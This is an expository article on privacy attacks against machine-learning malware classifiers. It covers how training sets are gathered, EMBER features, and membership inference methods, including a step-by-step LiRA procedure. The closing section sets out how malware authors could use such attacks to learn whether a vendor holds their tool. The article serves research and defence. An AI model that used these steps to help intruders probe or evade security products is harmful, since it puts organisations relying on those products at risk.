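# Malware classifiers and their training data: what attackers can learn, and how much it matters

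## How file classifiers are trained and what they might reveal

A malware classifier is a program that sorts files into malicious and benign. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are rules that an analyst writes to recognise one small family of malicious software. Signatures do badly on files that nobody has seen before, and machine learning partly makes up for this weakness. A vendor collects many files that it already knows to be malicious or benign, fits a statistical model to them, and uses the model to classify new files. A static file classifier classifies a file from its content without running it. This is faster and takes fewer resources than dynamic analysis, in which the vendor runs the file in a closed environment and records its behaviour.

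The files used to fit a classifier make up its training set. The finished model is a kind of summary of those files, so someone who studies its answers may be able to work out whether a particular file was in the training set, what sort of files the vendor had collected, or occasionally part of what a file contained. The potential harm depends on whose files they are and how they ended up in the training set.

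### How files reach the training set

Suppose a company's developer writes a small invoicing program for Windows, and a colleague opens it on a laptop that runs Microsoft Defender Antivirus. No antivirus vendor has seen this file before. According to Microsoft, models on the laptop examine such a file first. If they reach no clear verdict, Defender sends metadata to a cloud service: the file's size, its signer, several hashes (short fingerprints computed from its bytes), and some facts about the machine. If the metadata is also inconclusive, the service can request the file itself. By default, Defender uploads "safe samples" without asking. These are file types that do not commonly hold personal data, and they include .exe and .dll files, so Defender would upload the invoicing program if the service requested it. Defender asks the user before it uploads a file that probably contains personal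 information. An administrator can turn submission off or have everything sent, including macros from Word documents.

Microsoft treats the samples as customer data and follows the customer's choices about where and how long to keep them. In its privacy notes for the Mac version, Microsoft says it uses suspicious samples to improve the product's protection. That wording is broad enough to cover training a model but does not commit the company to doing so. Collecting samples from customers is an old and widespread practice. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) write in *EMBER2024* that large security companies gather malware through their deployed products and their clients' telemetry, and exchange files under sharing agreements.

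Another large source is VirusTotal, a service that scans any file a user submits with more than 70 antivirus engines and similar tools. VirusTotal's *How it works* explains that the service shares results with the participating vendors, who use them to improve their own systems, and that it may give premium customers the files themselves. Users sometimes upload confidential files by accident. VirusTotal has a help page for them, and ThreatDown's *Accidental VirusTotal upload is a valuable reminder* recalls a warning from Germany's federal information security office about semi-automated uploads, some of them confidential documents. VirusTotal promises in *Private Scanning* not to share files submitted through that service with third parties, but users then don't get the partner engines' verdicts, which are the main reason most people use VirusTotal.

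A commercial training set can therefore contain customers' submissions, programs that a firm wrote for its own use, and documents, as well as malware that circulates publicly. It can also contain benign files that the product once flagged by mistake. A vendor that learns of a false alarm has good reason to add the file to the next training set with a benign label, since the error suggests that the collection had too few files like it. Outsiders rarely see this data. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) lists customer privacy and the wish to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers among the barriers to releasing security datasets. Academic researchers mostly work with public collections instead.

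Every training file needs a label, and nobody can inspect millions of programs by hand, so the makers of public datasets rely on the results of antivirus engines. Joyce and colleagues retrieved VirusTotal's results for each file. They made sure that every apparently benign file had been scanned at least 30 days after it first appeared, which gave antivirus companies time to add detection for new malware. They labeled a file benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if it was flagged by at least five engines with no known business ties to one another. They discarded everything in between. The invoicing program would enter such a dataset as benign if no engine flagged it, and would be left out if two did.

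EMBER2024 also excludes near-duplicates, files almost identical to one already chosen. But the check compared each file only with others from the same week, so variants from different weeks could both stay in. Malware families vary widely in size: twelve account for 34% of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. For a file from one of the largest families, it is therefore hard to tell whether the file itself was in the training set or only a similar one.

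### From bytes to a verdict

Windows programs follow a layout called the Portable Executable (PE) format. The operating system uses the headers at the front to load the program, and the sections after them hold the code, data and resources such as icons. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presented a dataset of 1.1 million files and a method for turning such files into numbers, which has been the standard one for most of the past decade. The method extracts eight groups of features. Five come from parsing the format: general information, header fields, section properties, the functions the program imports from Windows libraries, and those it exports for other programs to call. The other three need no parsing. One is a histogram of how often each of the 256 byte values occurs, another relates byte values to the randomness of the bytes around them, and the last contains statistics on readable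 strings.

The paper's example record describes a file of 33,334 bytes that imports 41 functions, including GetTickCount, which reports how long the machine has been running. Its code section takes up 3,584 bytes. The file contains 170 readable strings, averaging about eight characters, and no web addresses.

A model needs the same number of values for every file, but one program imports 41 functions and another 900. Anderson and Roth therefore used feature hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each function name to one of 1,024 slots. Unrelated names sometimes share a slot. Each file becomes a row of 2,351 numbers, which leaves out much of the original. The histogram records how often each byte occurs but not the order, and Anderson and Roth kept only statistics about the strings, partly because the text inside some benign files might be private. The version released with EMBER2024 has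 2,568 numbers and covers more, including details of the code-signing certificate, traces of the tools that built the program, and 76 specific strings or string patterns.

The baseline model for both datasets is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, built with the open-source package LightGBM. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features (does the file import more than 40 functions? is its code section unusually random?) that ends in a leaf, and each leaf holds a number. Training builds one tree, measures its error against the labels, adds a second tree to reduce that error, and repeats. A new file lands in one leaf of each tree, and the model adds up the numbers in those leaves. If the sum is F, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−F)), which lies between 0 (benign) and 1 (malicious). Anderson and Roth used 100 trees with up to 31 leaves each. Joyce and colleagues used 500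 trees with up to 64 leaves each, and required at least 100 training files in every leaf, so no leaf could contain just one file.

The model gives each file a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a file is labeled malicious. With the threshold at 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model detected 92.99% of the malicious files in the test set and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones. The test set had 100,000 files of each kind, so the model missed about 7,000 malicious files and raised fewer than 100 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to allow 1% false alarms raised detection above 98.2%. Vendors care a great deal about false alarms because most files on most computers are harmless, and customers soon remove a product that blocks software they need. Vendors also combine the model with signatures, allowlists and blocklists, so the verdict a user sees may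 not come from the model alone.

Neural networks that read raw bytes don't need feature extraction. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, MalConv, which can read about two million bytes. It first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers, because byte 200 is no closer in meaning to 201 than to 7. Then 128 filters, each trained to respond to some pattern, scan the file in 500-byte windows. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurred, so the score depends on at most 128 stretches of the program.

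Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the files behind their own dataset and found it slightly worse than the trees. It detected 92.2% of malware at a false alarm rate under 0.1%, and 97.3% at a rate under 1%. Training took ten days on two graphics processors, while the trees took three hours on a laptop (plus 20 hours to compute the features). The gap in accuracy has since narrowed. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on identical data and tested them on files from the same period and from five years later. Deep networks rivalled the feature-based models on the contemporary files, but most degraded more under drift, the change over time in the files a classifier is given, and feature-based models led on almost every measure. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) still uses LightGBM on engineered features as the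 reference detector.

Even so, raw-byte models are improving. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) adapted a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to read the first 50,000 bytes of a program. On about 30,000 test files, it missed 1.42% of the malware and raised false alarms on 1.94% of the benign files, compared with 3.56% for MalConv. This is a clear improvement over older networks, but the false-alarm rate is still about 19 times the 0.1% at which Anderson and Roth set their threshold.

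EMBER2024 is the current public dataset. It describes 3,238,315 files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Like its predecessor, it contains hashes, features and labels but not the files themselves. For each file type in the table, half of the files are malicious.

| File type | What it is | Training files | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win32 | 32-bit Windows programs | 1,560,000 | 360,000 |
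| Win64 | 64-bit Windows programs | 520,000 | 120,000 |
| .NET | Programs for Microsoft's .NET platform | 260,000 | 60,000 |
| APK | Android apps | 208,000 | 48,000 |
| PDF | Documents | 52,000 | 12,000 |
| ELF | Linux programs | 26,000 | 6,000 |

The training files come from the first 52 weeks and the test files from the following twelve. On the full test set, the LightGBM baseline detects 94.48% of the malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. The baseline models do much worse on a separate challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every engine on VirusTotal missed at first. CrowdStrike presents the challenge set as a remedy for the 2018 dataset, which had become so easy that it no longer distinguished good methods from mediocre ones.

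A model can also do well on its own collection for the wrong reasons. Raff and colleagues report that when researchers took their benign files from a clean installation of Windows, their models learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign" and failed on files from elsewhere. For MalConv, Raff and colleagues used 400,000 files from an antivirus company, and later two million. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, deliberately produced a similar failure. He trained MalConv and LightGBM on a collection of 184,103 Windows files but held out all the benign programs that came from one toolchain, the set of compilers and libraries that turns source code into a program. MalConv then gave 18% of the held-out programs a score above 0.999, and at any threshold that kept false alarms to 1% it detected no malware. LightGBM still detected 99.2%. MalConv had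 learned the make-up of its collection, and its mistakes showed what was missing from that collection.

A model can also memorise individual files. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, and a wide gap suggests that the model has memorised particulars. Raff and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on random chunks of programs rather than whole programs. Accuracy reached as much as 95% on the training data but only 65% to 80% on new files. Most chunks contain nothing that bears on whether the program is malicious, so the network could classify them correctly only by memorising them. The finished MalConv avoids this particular problem, though its designers report that every architecture they tried tended to overfit.

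### What an outsider might learn

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks that exploit such traces as "privacy" attacks, but notes that traditional security taxonomies would more often use the term "confidentiality". That term is a better fit for a company's programs. Attackers may be after four different things.

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given file was in its training set. Files in the training set are called members, and all others are non-members. For example, a competitor who has obtained the invoicing program might test whether an antivirus vendor trained on it. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) defines the attack as starting from the exact data point, so the attacker already has the file and learns only whether it was used for training. Attacks usually rely on the fact that models tend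 to make slightly more confident predictions on files they were trained on.

Property inference means learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as its sources or proportions. Someone who noticed how Canale's MalConv treated harmless programs from the missing toolchain could reasonably have guessed that the training set lacked them. De Cristofaro defines property inference more narrowly, as learning something true of a subset of the training data but not of the class in general. The example fits that definition too.

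In reconstruction, the attacker recovers all or part of a training example from the model, such as the address of an internal server that the developer left in the invoicing program. Model inversion, a weaker result that often goes by a similar name, produces a typical representative of a class. NIST points out that its output resembles the training images without reproducing any of them. An attacker would learn little about any one victim from a composite of a thousand ransomware samples.

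Model extraction means building a working copy of a model from its outputs. For example, a rival vendor could submit many files to a classifier, record the scores, and train its own classifier to give the same ones. The copy must match the original's behaviour but not its internal numbers. Extraction exposes the vendor's product, not the training files directly, but NIST describes it as often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker can examine a copy at leisure. An attacker who can only send queries and read the outputs has black-box access, and one who knows the model's inner workings has white-box access.

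Attacks that seek information about training data can succeed even when a classifier makes no mistakes. They differ from evasion and poisoning, which make a classifier give wrong answers. In evasion, the better-known attack on malware classifiers, someone alters a malicious file so that the classifier passes it. In poisoning, someone plants or alters training data to corrupt a later version of the model. NIST cites a case on VirusTotal where attackers submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family and caused that family to be misclassified. In practice, one kind of attack can help with another. An attacker who has copied a model can often evade it as well, and researchers have found that planting data beforehand can make property inference more accurate.

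### Two sets of error rates

A classifier's true and false positives are easy to confuse with those of a membership attack on it. For the classifier, a positive is a file it calls malicious. Its detection rate is the share of malicious files it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign files it wrongly flags. For the attack, a positive is a file the attacker names as a member of the training set. The attack's true-positive rate is the share of members correctly named, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members wrongly named. If the invoicing program was in the training set and the product lets it run, it is a negative for the classifier and should be a positive for the attack. A classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate may be easy or hard to attack.

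Precision is the share of files an attack flags as members that really are members, and it depends on how common members are among the files tested. Suppose an attack has a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 50 members and 10 non-members, so its precision is 83%. If the attacker can't narrow the search and tests the same 1,000 members among 100,000 non-members, the attack still flags 50 members, but it also flags 1,000 files that the vendor never trained on, and precision drops below 5%.

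## How an attacker tests whether a file was in the training set

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a file was in the training set. The competitor with a copy of the invoicing program can easily submit it to the vendor's classifier and read the score. The hard part is estimating what the score would have been if the file had not been in the training set, and attacks differ mainly in how well they do this.

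Researchers measure these attacks with a guessing game. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which someone draws a training set at random from a population, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. The attacker receives an example from the training set if the coin lands heads, or a fresh example from the same population if it lands tails. The attacker also gets the example's correct label and access to the model, and must guess how the coin fell. Both kinds of example come from the same population, so only the model can help the attacker do better than chance. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

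### Guessing from the classifier's mistakes

The simplest attack guesses "member" when the classifier gets a file right and "non-member" when it gets the file wrong. The attack's true-positive rate is therefore the classifier's accuracy on its training files, and its false-positive rate is the classifier's accuracy on new files. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attack's advantage, which is the difference between these two rates, equals the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two accuracies.

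The gap attack flags a file as a member of the training set if the classifier labels it correctly. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) treats it as the baseline that a cleverer method has to beat. On a balanced set of members and non-members, its accuracy is 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2. Suppose a malware classifier has 99.9% accuracy on its training files and 98.5% on new ones. The attack is then right 50.7% of the time. Out of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 999 members and 985 non-members, so a flag is almost useless as evidence of membership. The absence of a flag is more informative, because 15 of the 16 unflagged files are non-members.

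A wide gap is therefore enough for membership inference to work, but a narrow one doesn't rule it out. Yeom and colleagues demonstrated this with a training program designed to leak which examples it trained on. For every real example, the program uses a secret key to compute some artificial ones and adds them to the training set. The finished model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone who has the key can recompute the artificial examples for a given file and check whether the model gives the planted answers. No honest vendor would do this, but the construction proves that accuracy figures alone can't show that a model keeps its training data private.

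### Setting a threshold on the score

A score gives the attacker more information than just whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. Training pushes the score of each training file towards its label, so training files tend to get more extreme scores than other files. The usual measure is the loss, −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a classifier gives a malicious file a score of 0.98, the loss is 0.02, and if it gives the file 0.70, the loss is 0.36. The attacker picks a threshold and classifies every file whose loss falls below it as a training file.

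An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the model's confidence instead of the loss. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its most likely class. The attacker can also use the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. For n classes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the normalised entropy is −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) compared loss, confidence and entropy in one of its attacks on image classifiers. Loss worked best, and confidence and entropy performed about equally well.

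With only two classes, confidence and entropy are equivalent tests. Entropy always falls as confidence rises, so a threshold on either can flag the same files. For example, a score of 0.70 has an entropy of 0.88, and a score of 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14. Loss differs only on files that the classifier gets wrong. If a harmless program gets a score of 0.98, confidence is high, which suggests membership, but the loss is 3.9, which strongly suggests the opposite.

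All these thresholds can be unreliable even for the examples that look most like members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on 25,000 of the images, kept 25,000 others as non-members, and applied a loss threshold. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member.

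Some images are so easy that a network classifies them with great confidence whether or not it trained on them. The images with the lowest loss therefore include many non-members, which makes the real members hard to pick out. Malware probably has the same problem. A new variant from a huge ransomware family could get a score of 0.999 from a classifier that never trained on that exact file.

### Learning the signs of membership from shadow models

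An attacker can learn from examples how to recognize files that were in the training set, instead of choosing a threshold by hand. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models for this purpose. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several models on it, in the same way as the target if possible. Because the attacker chose the training sets for these models, they know which files each set contains.

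The attacker next runs each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of records that it didn't train on, and labels the outputs "in" or "out" accordingly. The attacker then trains another classifier, the attack model, on these labelled outputs. The attack model takes a model's output and the record's correct class and predicts "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model for each class, because outputs differ between classes. Finally, the attacker submits the record of interest to the target and passes the target's output to the attack model.

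Shokri and colleagues tried this on models trained by Google's and Amazon's cloud services, without knowing what kind of models they were. In one test, Google's service trained a model to sort shoppers into 100 types, using 10,000 records that each listed which of 600 products a person had bought. With 20 shadow models, the attack found over 99% of the members, with a precision of 93.5% on a test set that was half members. The target was badly overfitted, with 99.9% accuracy on its training data and 65.9% on new data. But the gap attack would have had a precision of only about 60% on the same model, so the shadow-model attack used much more than the gap in accuracy.

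The attacker may not need real data. Shokri and colleagues also trained shadow models on artificial shopping records, generated using only each product's overall popularity, and the attack's precision was still 79.5%. When they instead trained the shadow models on records found by searching for inputs that the target classified confidently, which took about 156 queries per record, precision was 89.6%, but the attack found only about half of the members. Shopping records made of yes-or-no entries are easy to invent, and Shokri and colleagues warn that the search may fail on complicated inputs such as high-resolution images. It may also fail on whole programs, which are similarly complicated.

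### Why average accuracy fell out of favour

The early papers mostly reported how often an attack was right on a balanced set. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does any harm.

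One proposal is to judge attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that setting, an attack may wrongly flag one in every thousand files that weren't in the training set, and the true-positive rate is the share of training files it correctly flags. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of them. Malware researchers already judge classifiers this way, for much the same reason: a few confident, correct alarms are more useful than guesses on every file that are only slightly better than chance. Unlike precision, the two rates don't depend on what share of the tested files were in the training set, which an outsider seldom knows.

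Most of the older attacks did badly on this measure. On CIFAR-10, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the loss threshold found no members, and Shokri and colleagues' method found 0.3% of them. Shadow models had improved the rule, but the attack model still applied the same rule to every example in a class, whether the example was easy or hard to classify.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, builds a separate test for every file. It relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. The lemma concerns a choice between two hypotheses at a fixed false-positive rate. No test can find more true positives than one that divides the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other and sets a threshold on the ratio. Ideally the evidence would be the entire model, but nobody can calculate the probability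 of obtaining one particular model. LiRA therefore uses a single number, based on the probability that the model gives to the file's correct label. The attack has five steps:

1. Collect a pool of files similar to the vendor's and train many shadow models on random subsets of it, so that the file in question is in half of the subsets and missing from the rest.
2. Run the file through every shadow model and record p, the probability of the correct label.
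3. Convert each p to log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Fit a normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the file, and another to the values from models that did not. Each needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
5. Run the file through the vendor's classifier, convert its p in the same way, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker flags the file as a member. The attacker can use the same shadow models to test thousands of files, provided each file is in about half of the training subsets.

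The conversion in step 3 is needed because raw probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and don't follow a bell curve, while the converted values roughly do. For boosted trees, the conversion undoes the last step of scoring and returns F, the sum of the leaf values, for a malicious file and −F for a benign one.

Suppose the competitor runs LiRA on the invoicing program, which is benign. The converted values average 3 for the shadow models trained without the program and 5 for those trained with it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The vendor's classifier gives 5.5. This is half a standard deviation from the "with" average, where the height of the normal curve is 0.352, and two and a half from the "without" average, where the height is 0.0175. The ratio of these heights is e³, or about 20 to 1 in favour of membership. If the competitor began by thinking membership was as likely as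 not, the probability is now 95%.

Converted to ordinary scores, the averages of 3 and 5 are 0.047 and 0.0067, and the vendor's classifier gave 0.0041. Any sensible detection threshold would pass the program at all three scores, so the evidence of membership comes entirely from differences that have no practical effect on the product's user.

The same observed value could provide almost no evidence about another file. For a common Windows utility, models might average 6 without it and 6.2 with it, again with a standard deviation of 1. An observed value of 5.5 would then give a ratio of about 0.9, which is very slight evidence against membership. A fixed loss threshold would give the same result for both programs.

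Steps 1 to 5 describe the online version of LiRA, which needs new shadow models for every new batch of files. An offline version uses only models that did not train on the file, so the attacker can prepare them in advance. The attacker then calculates how unlikely a value at least as high as the observed one would be for a non-member. In the invoicing example, a non-member would reach 5.5 or higher about 0.6% of the time, so the attacker would flag the program at a false-positive rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. The stricter rate requires a value of at least 6.09, which the program would reach only about 14% of the time even if it was in the training set.

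Around the same time, *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) also treated membership inference as hypothesis testing with separately trained models. As Carlini and colleagues describe it, the test counts how many of those models give the example a loss as low as the target's, without assuming a normal distribution. With 256 models, it can't aim for a false-positive rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. LiRA can extrapolate to rarer errors because it assumes a normal distribution, but the results may be wrong if the real values are distributed differently.

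### What LiRA found, and what it costs

Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models to compare LiRA with the older attacks, and their results changed the field's standards. CIFAR-100 is a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

| Attack | Members found on CIFAR-10 at 0.1% false positives | Members found on CIFAR-100 at 0.1% false positives | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
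|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' shadow models | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

LiRA's average accuracy is only a few points higher than that of a plain loss threshold, but at low false-positive rates it finds members where the threshold finds none. The gain was much smaller on a small language model, where LiRA found 1.4% of members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) still treats LiRA as the reference attack, but reports that it is considerably weaker against models trained with stronger precautions against overfitting.

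Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. Giving each image its own threshold raised the share of members found from 0% to 1.7%, converting the probabilities raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from querying the model with mirrored and shifted copies of each image, which had also been used in training. Programs have no obvious equivalent of a mirror image, so 5.6% is the better figure to apply to files, though possibly none of these figures applies.

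The generalisation gap was a poor guide to how well LiRA works. Wider gaps went with more leakage overall, but some models with identical gaps differed a hundredfold in the share of members that LiRA found. More accurate models tended to be easier to attack.

Some examples are also far more exposed than others. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the training set and measured the separation between the "with" and "without" curves, which is the difference between their averages divided by the sum of their standard deviations. The separation was close to 0 for ordinary images, higher for images from a different source, and much higher for images with deliberately wrong labels. The file in the invoicing example, with averages of 3 and 5, has a separation of 1, which makes it unusually exposed. A program that one firm wrote for itself might well be unusually exposed too. So might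 a harmless program that the vendor once flagged by mistake and then added to the training set as benign, because models trained without it would tend to call it malicious.

Most of the computing time goes into training the shadow models. The image models took about six minutes each, so 256 of them need roughly a day on one machine. Malware classifiers take longer to train. At the speeds Anderson and Roth reported in 2018, 64 sets of boosted trees would take eight days on a laptop, and 64 copies of MalConv would take 640 days on a pair of graphics processors. Carlini and colleagues found little benefit beyond 64 shadow models. With as few as 16, the attack was nearly as good if it used one standard deviation for all examples instead of estimating a separate one for each. With only two, LiRA is hardly better than guessing, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats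 of Membership Inference* (2026). The review describes a later attack, RMIA, that compares the example with randomly chosen others and gets comparable results with one to four models.

The shadow models don't have to be perfect copies of the target. LiRA worked equally well when the attacker's data had no overlap with the target's training set, and almost as well when the shadow models had a slightly different network design. It found a smaller share of members when the attacker's data came from a different source, which is probably the more serious obstacle for an outsider trying to imitate a vendor's private collection.

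*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes an attack that uses no shadow models. It runs the target model on images that resemble the one in question and uses their scores for the "without" curve. The lookalikes must be close enough to be comparable, but if they are too close, the model's memorization of the original affects their scores too, and the signal shrinks. In tests on three image collections, the method clearly beat the previous attack that needed only one model, but the test images all had deliberately wrong labels, which makes membership easier to detect. Malware families would offer plenty of lookalikes, but many of these could be in the training set themselves, which would make them useless as stand-ins for non-members.

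### Attacks that use only the verdict

A product may show only its verdict, "malicious" or "clean", without the score. The gap attack still works, but it can't distinguish between two files that the classifier labels correctly. Label-only attacks recover some of the missing detail by altering the input until the verdict changes. The verdict changes at the decision boundary, and the attacker can use the original input's distance from that boundary in place of the score.

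Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain why with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability p. For this model, the distance to the boundary is exactly the absolute value of log(p/(1 − p)) divided by a constant, so measuring the distance gives an attacker the same information as reading the score. The relation is only approximate for neural networks, and the argument applies less well to boosted trees because their scores change in jumps.

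Members tend to lie further from the boundary than non-members. On the most overfitted of their CIFAR-10 models, Li and Zhang had to change members about ten times as much as non-members before the label flipped (average distances of 1.08 and 0.11). Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that measuring this distance worked about as well as reading the scores. On CIFAR-100, the distance attack was right 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack that used the full output and 83.5% for the gap attack. For shopping records, they flipped entries at random and counted how often the label stayed the same. This attack was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the gap attack.

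The drawback of this attack is that it needs many queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed about 2,500 per image to match the score-based attack, and allowed 10,000 for each shopping record. They estimated the cost at around 25 cents per image, so the attacker's larger worry is that somebody notices the queries. Li and Zhang describe an alternative in which the attacker never sends the file in question to the target. The attacker asks the target to label a separate collection, trains a local model on those labels, and applies a loss threshold to the local model's output for the file. Traces of membership carry over to the local model, even though it was trained on neither the members nor the non-members in the test.

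These label-only results are averages, and the attacks do worse under a strict limit on false positives. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier label-only attacks on a CIFAR-10 model and let each one identify as few as 1% of the members, so that it could flag only the images it was surest about. The best precision was 71.4%, with about 6,000 queries per image. The paper's own attack reached 96.2% with one query. It uses the attacker's own models to estimate how large a change to an image would flip its label if the target had not trained on it. If the target's label stays the same after that change, the attack flags the image as a member. The improvement comes from adjusting the test to each example, as LiRA does.

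### Why two classes reveal less than a hundred

Most of these results come from models with ten or a hundred classes, but a malware classifier usually has two. Shokri and colleagues tested the effect of the number of classes by dividing the same shopping data into 2, 10, 20, 50 or 100 types of customer. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the precision that the gap attack would have on a balanced set.

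| Classes | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Precision of the shadow-model attack | Precision of the gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% | 56.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% | 60.3% |

The two-class model has almost the same accuracies as the malware classifier in the earlier calculation, and the attack on it was barely better than random guessing. *Use the Spear as a Shield* (2020) repeated the test on the same kind of data and reported similar results. An attack was right 49.5% of the time with two classes and 76.0% of the time with a hundred.

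Attacks work better on models with more classes partly because sorting into more classes is harder, which widens the generalisation gap. The gap can't be the whole reason, because the shadow-model attack far outperforms the gap attack with 50 or 100 classes but adds almost nothing with two. A hundred-class model returns a hundred probabilities, and the way it spreads the small ones can differ between members and non-members. A two-class model returns two probabilities that always add up to 1, so the second gives the attacker no extra information. Shokri and colleagues add that a model with many classes has to retain more detail about its training data to tell the classes apart. *Towards Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks* (2018) also names the number of classes as a factor, based on tests with decision trees on seven datasets.

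An attacker has even less to work with if the product shows only a verdict. When Shokri and colleagues reduced a hundred-class model's output to a single label, their attack could still use the fact that members and non-members were misclassified into different classes. With a malware classifier, there is only one wrong class for each file, so this difference can't arise. Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran their label-only attack on a two-class model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With 10,000 queries per record, it was right 58.7% of the time, the same as the gap attack. Using the model's full output raised this only to 59.9%. The gap attack's accuracy implies a generalisation gap of about 17 points, far wider than a competent malware classifier should have.

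These two-class experiments all measured averages, though, and none used a separate test for each record. LiRA needs only one number per file, which a two-class score provides. Having two classes therefore doesn't protect a file if including it in the training set shifts its score by more than the score normally varies between training runs.

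## The case that leaked training data endangers organisations

*Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a cancer treatment centre to explain why membership of a training set can be worth hiding. The centre trains a model on its patients' records and lets outsiders query it. Bob, an employer, enters the health details he already has for a job applicant, Alice, and concludes from the model's answer that her record was in the training data. Because the dataset contains only the centre's patients, he infers that she was a patient there, and he hires someone else because he expects her healthcare to be expensive. Truex and colleagues say the centre is also harmed, because it paid to collect the data and build the model.

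With a malware classifier, the organisations that submitted files are in Alice's position, and the antivirus vendor is in the treatment centre's. The vendor's customers could also be harmed, since they rely on the classifier for protection. People who consider the risk serious worry about four main harms.

### A malware author checks whether defenders have a tool

Suppose a criminal group has written a tool for breaking into a few chosen companies. The tool is most useful while no defender has a copy. Once a vendor has one, it can write a signature, search for the tool on other customers' machines and link separate break-ins to the same group. The group has every byte of the file, so it can easily test whether the file was in the vendor's training data. It couldn't learn much from a verdict of "malicious", because a good classifier also flags malware it has never seen. But if the group found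 evidence that the file was in the training data, it would learn that the vendor has the tool. The group could then delete its traces and leave the victim's network before investigators had finished, and the victim might never find out what was taken.

This attacker also avoids the low precision that comes from searching for a few members among many non-members. If the group already thinks there is a 50% chance that the vendor has its tool, and an attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags the tool, the probability rises to 83%. But the group would probably prefer to learn that the tool is still unknown, and the attack is almost useless for that, because the probability falls only to 49% if the tool isn't flagged.

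The argument for this harm is based on what intruders would want to know rather than on a recorded case. Timing also limits the harm, because intruders can't learn from the classifier that a vendor has the file until the vendor retrains the classifier on it.

### An intruder looks for gaps in a vendor's collection

If an intruder with several tools knew which malware families were missing from the training data of the target's vendor, they could choose a tool from one of those families. Every customer with the same product would have the same weakness, because they all use the same model.

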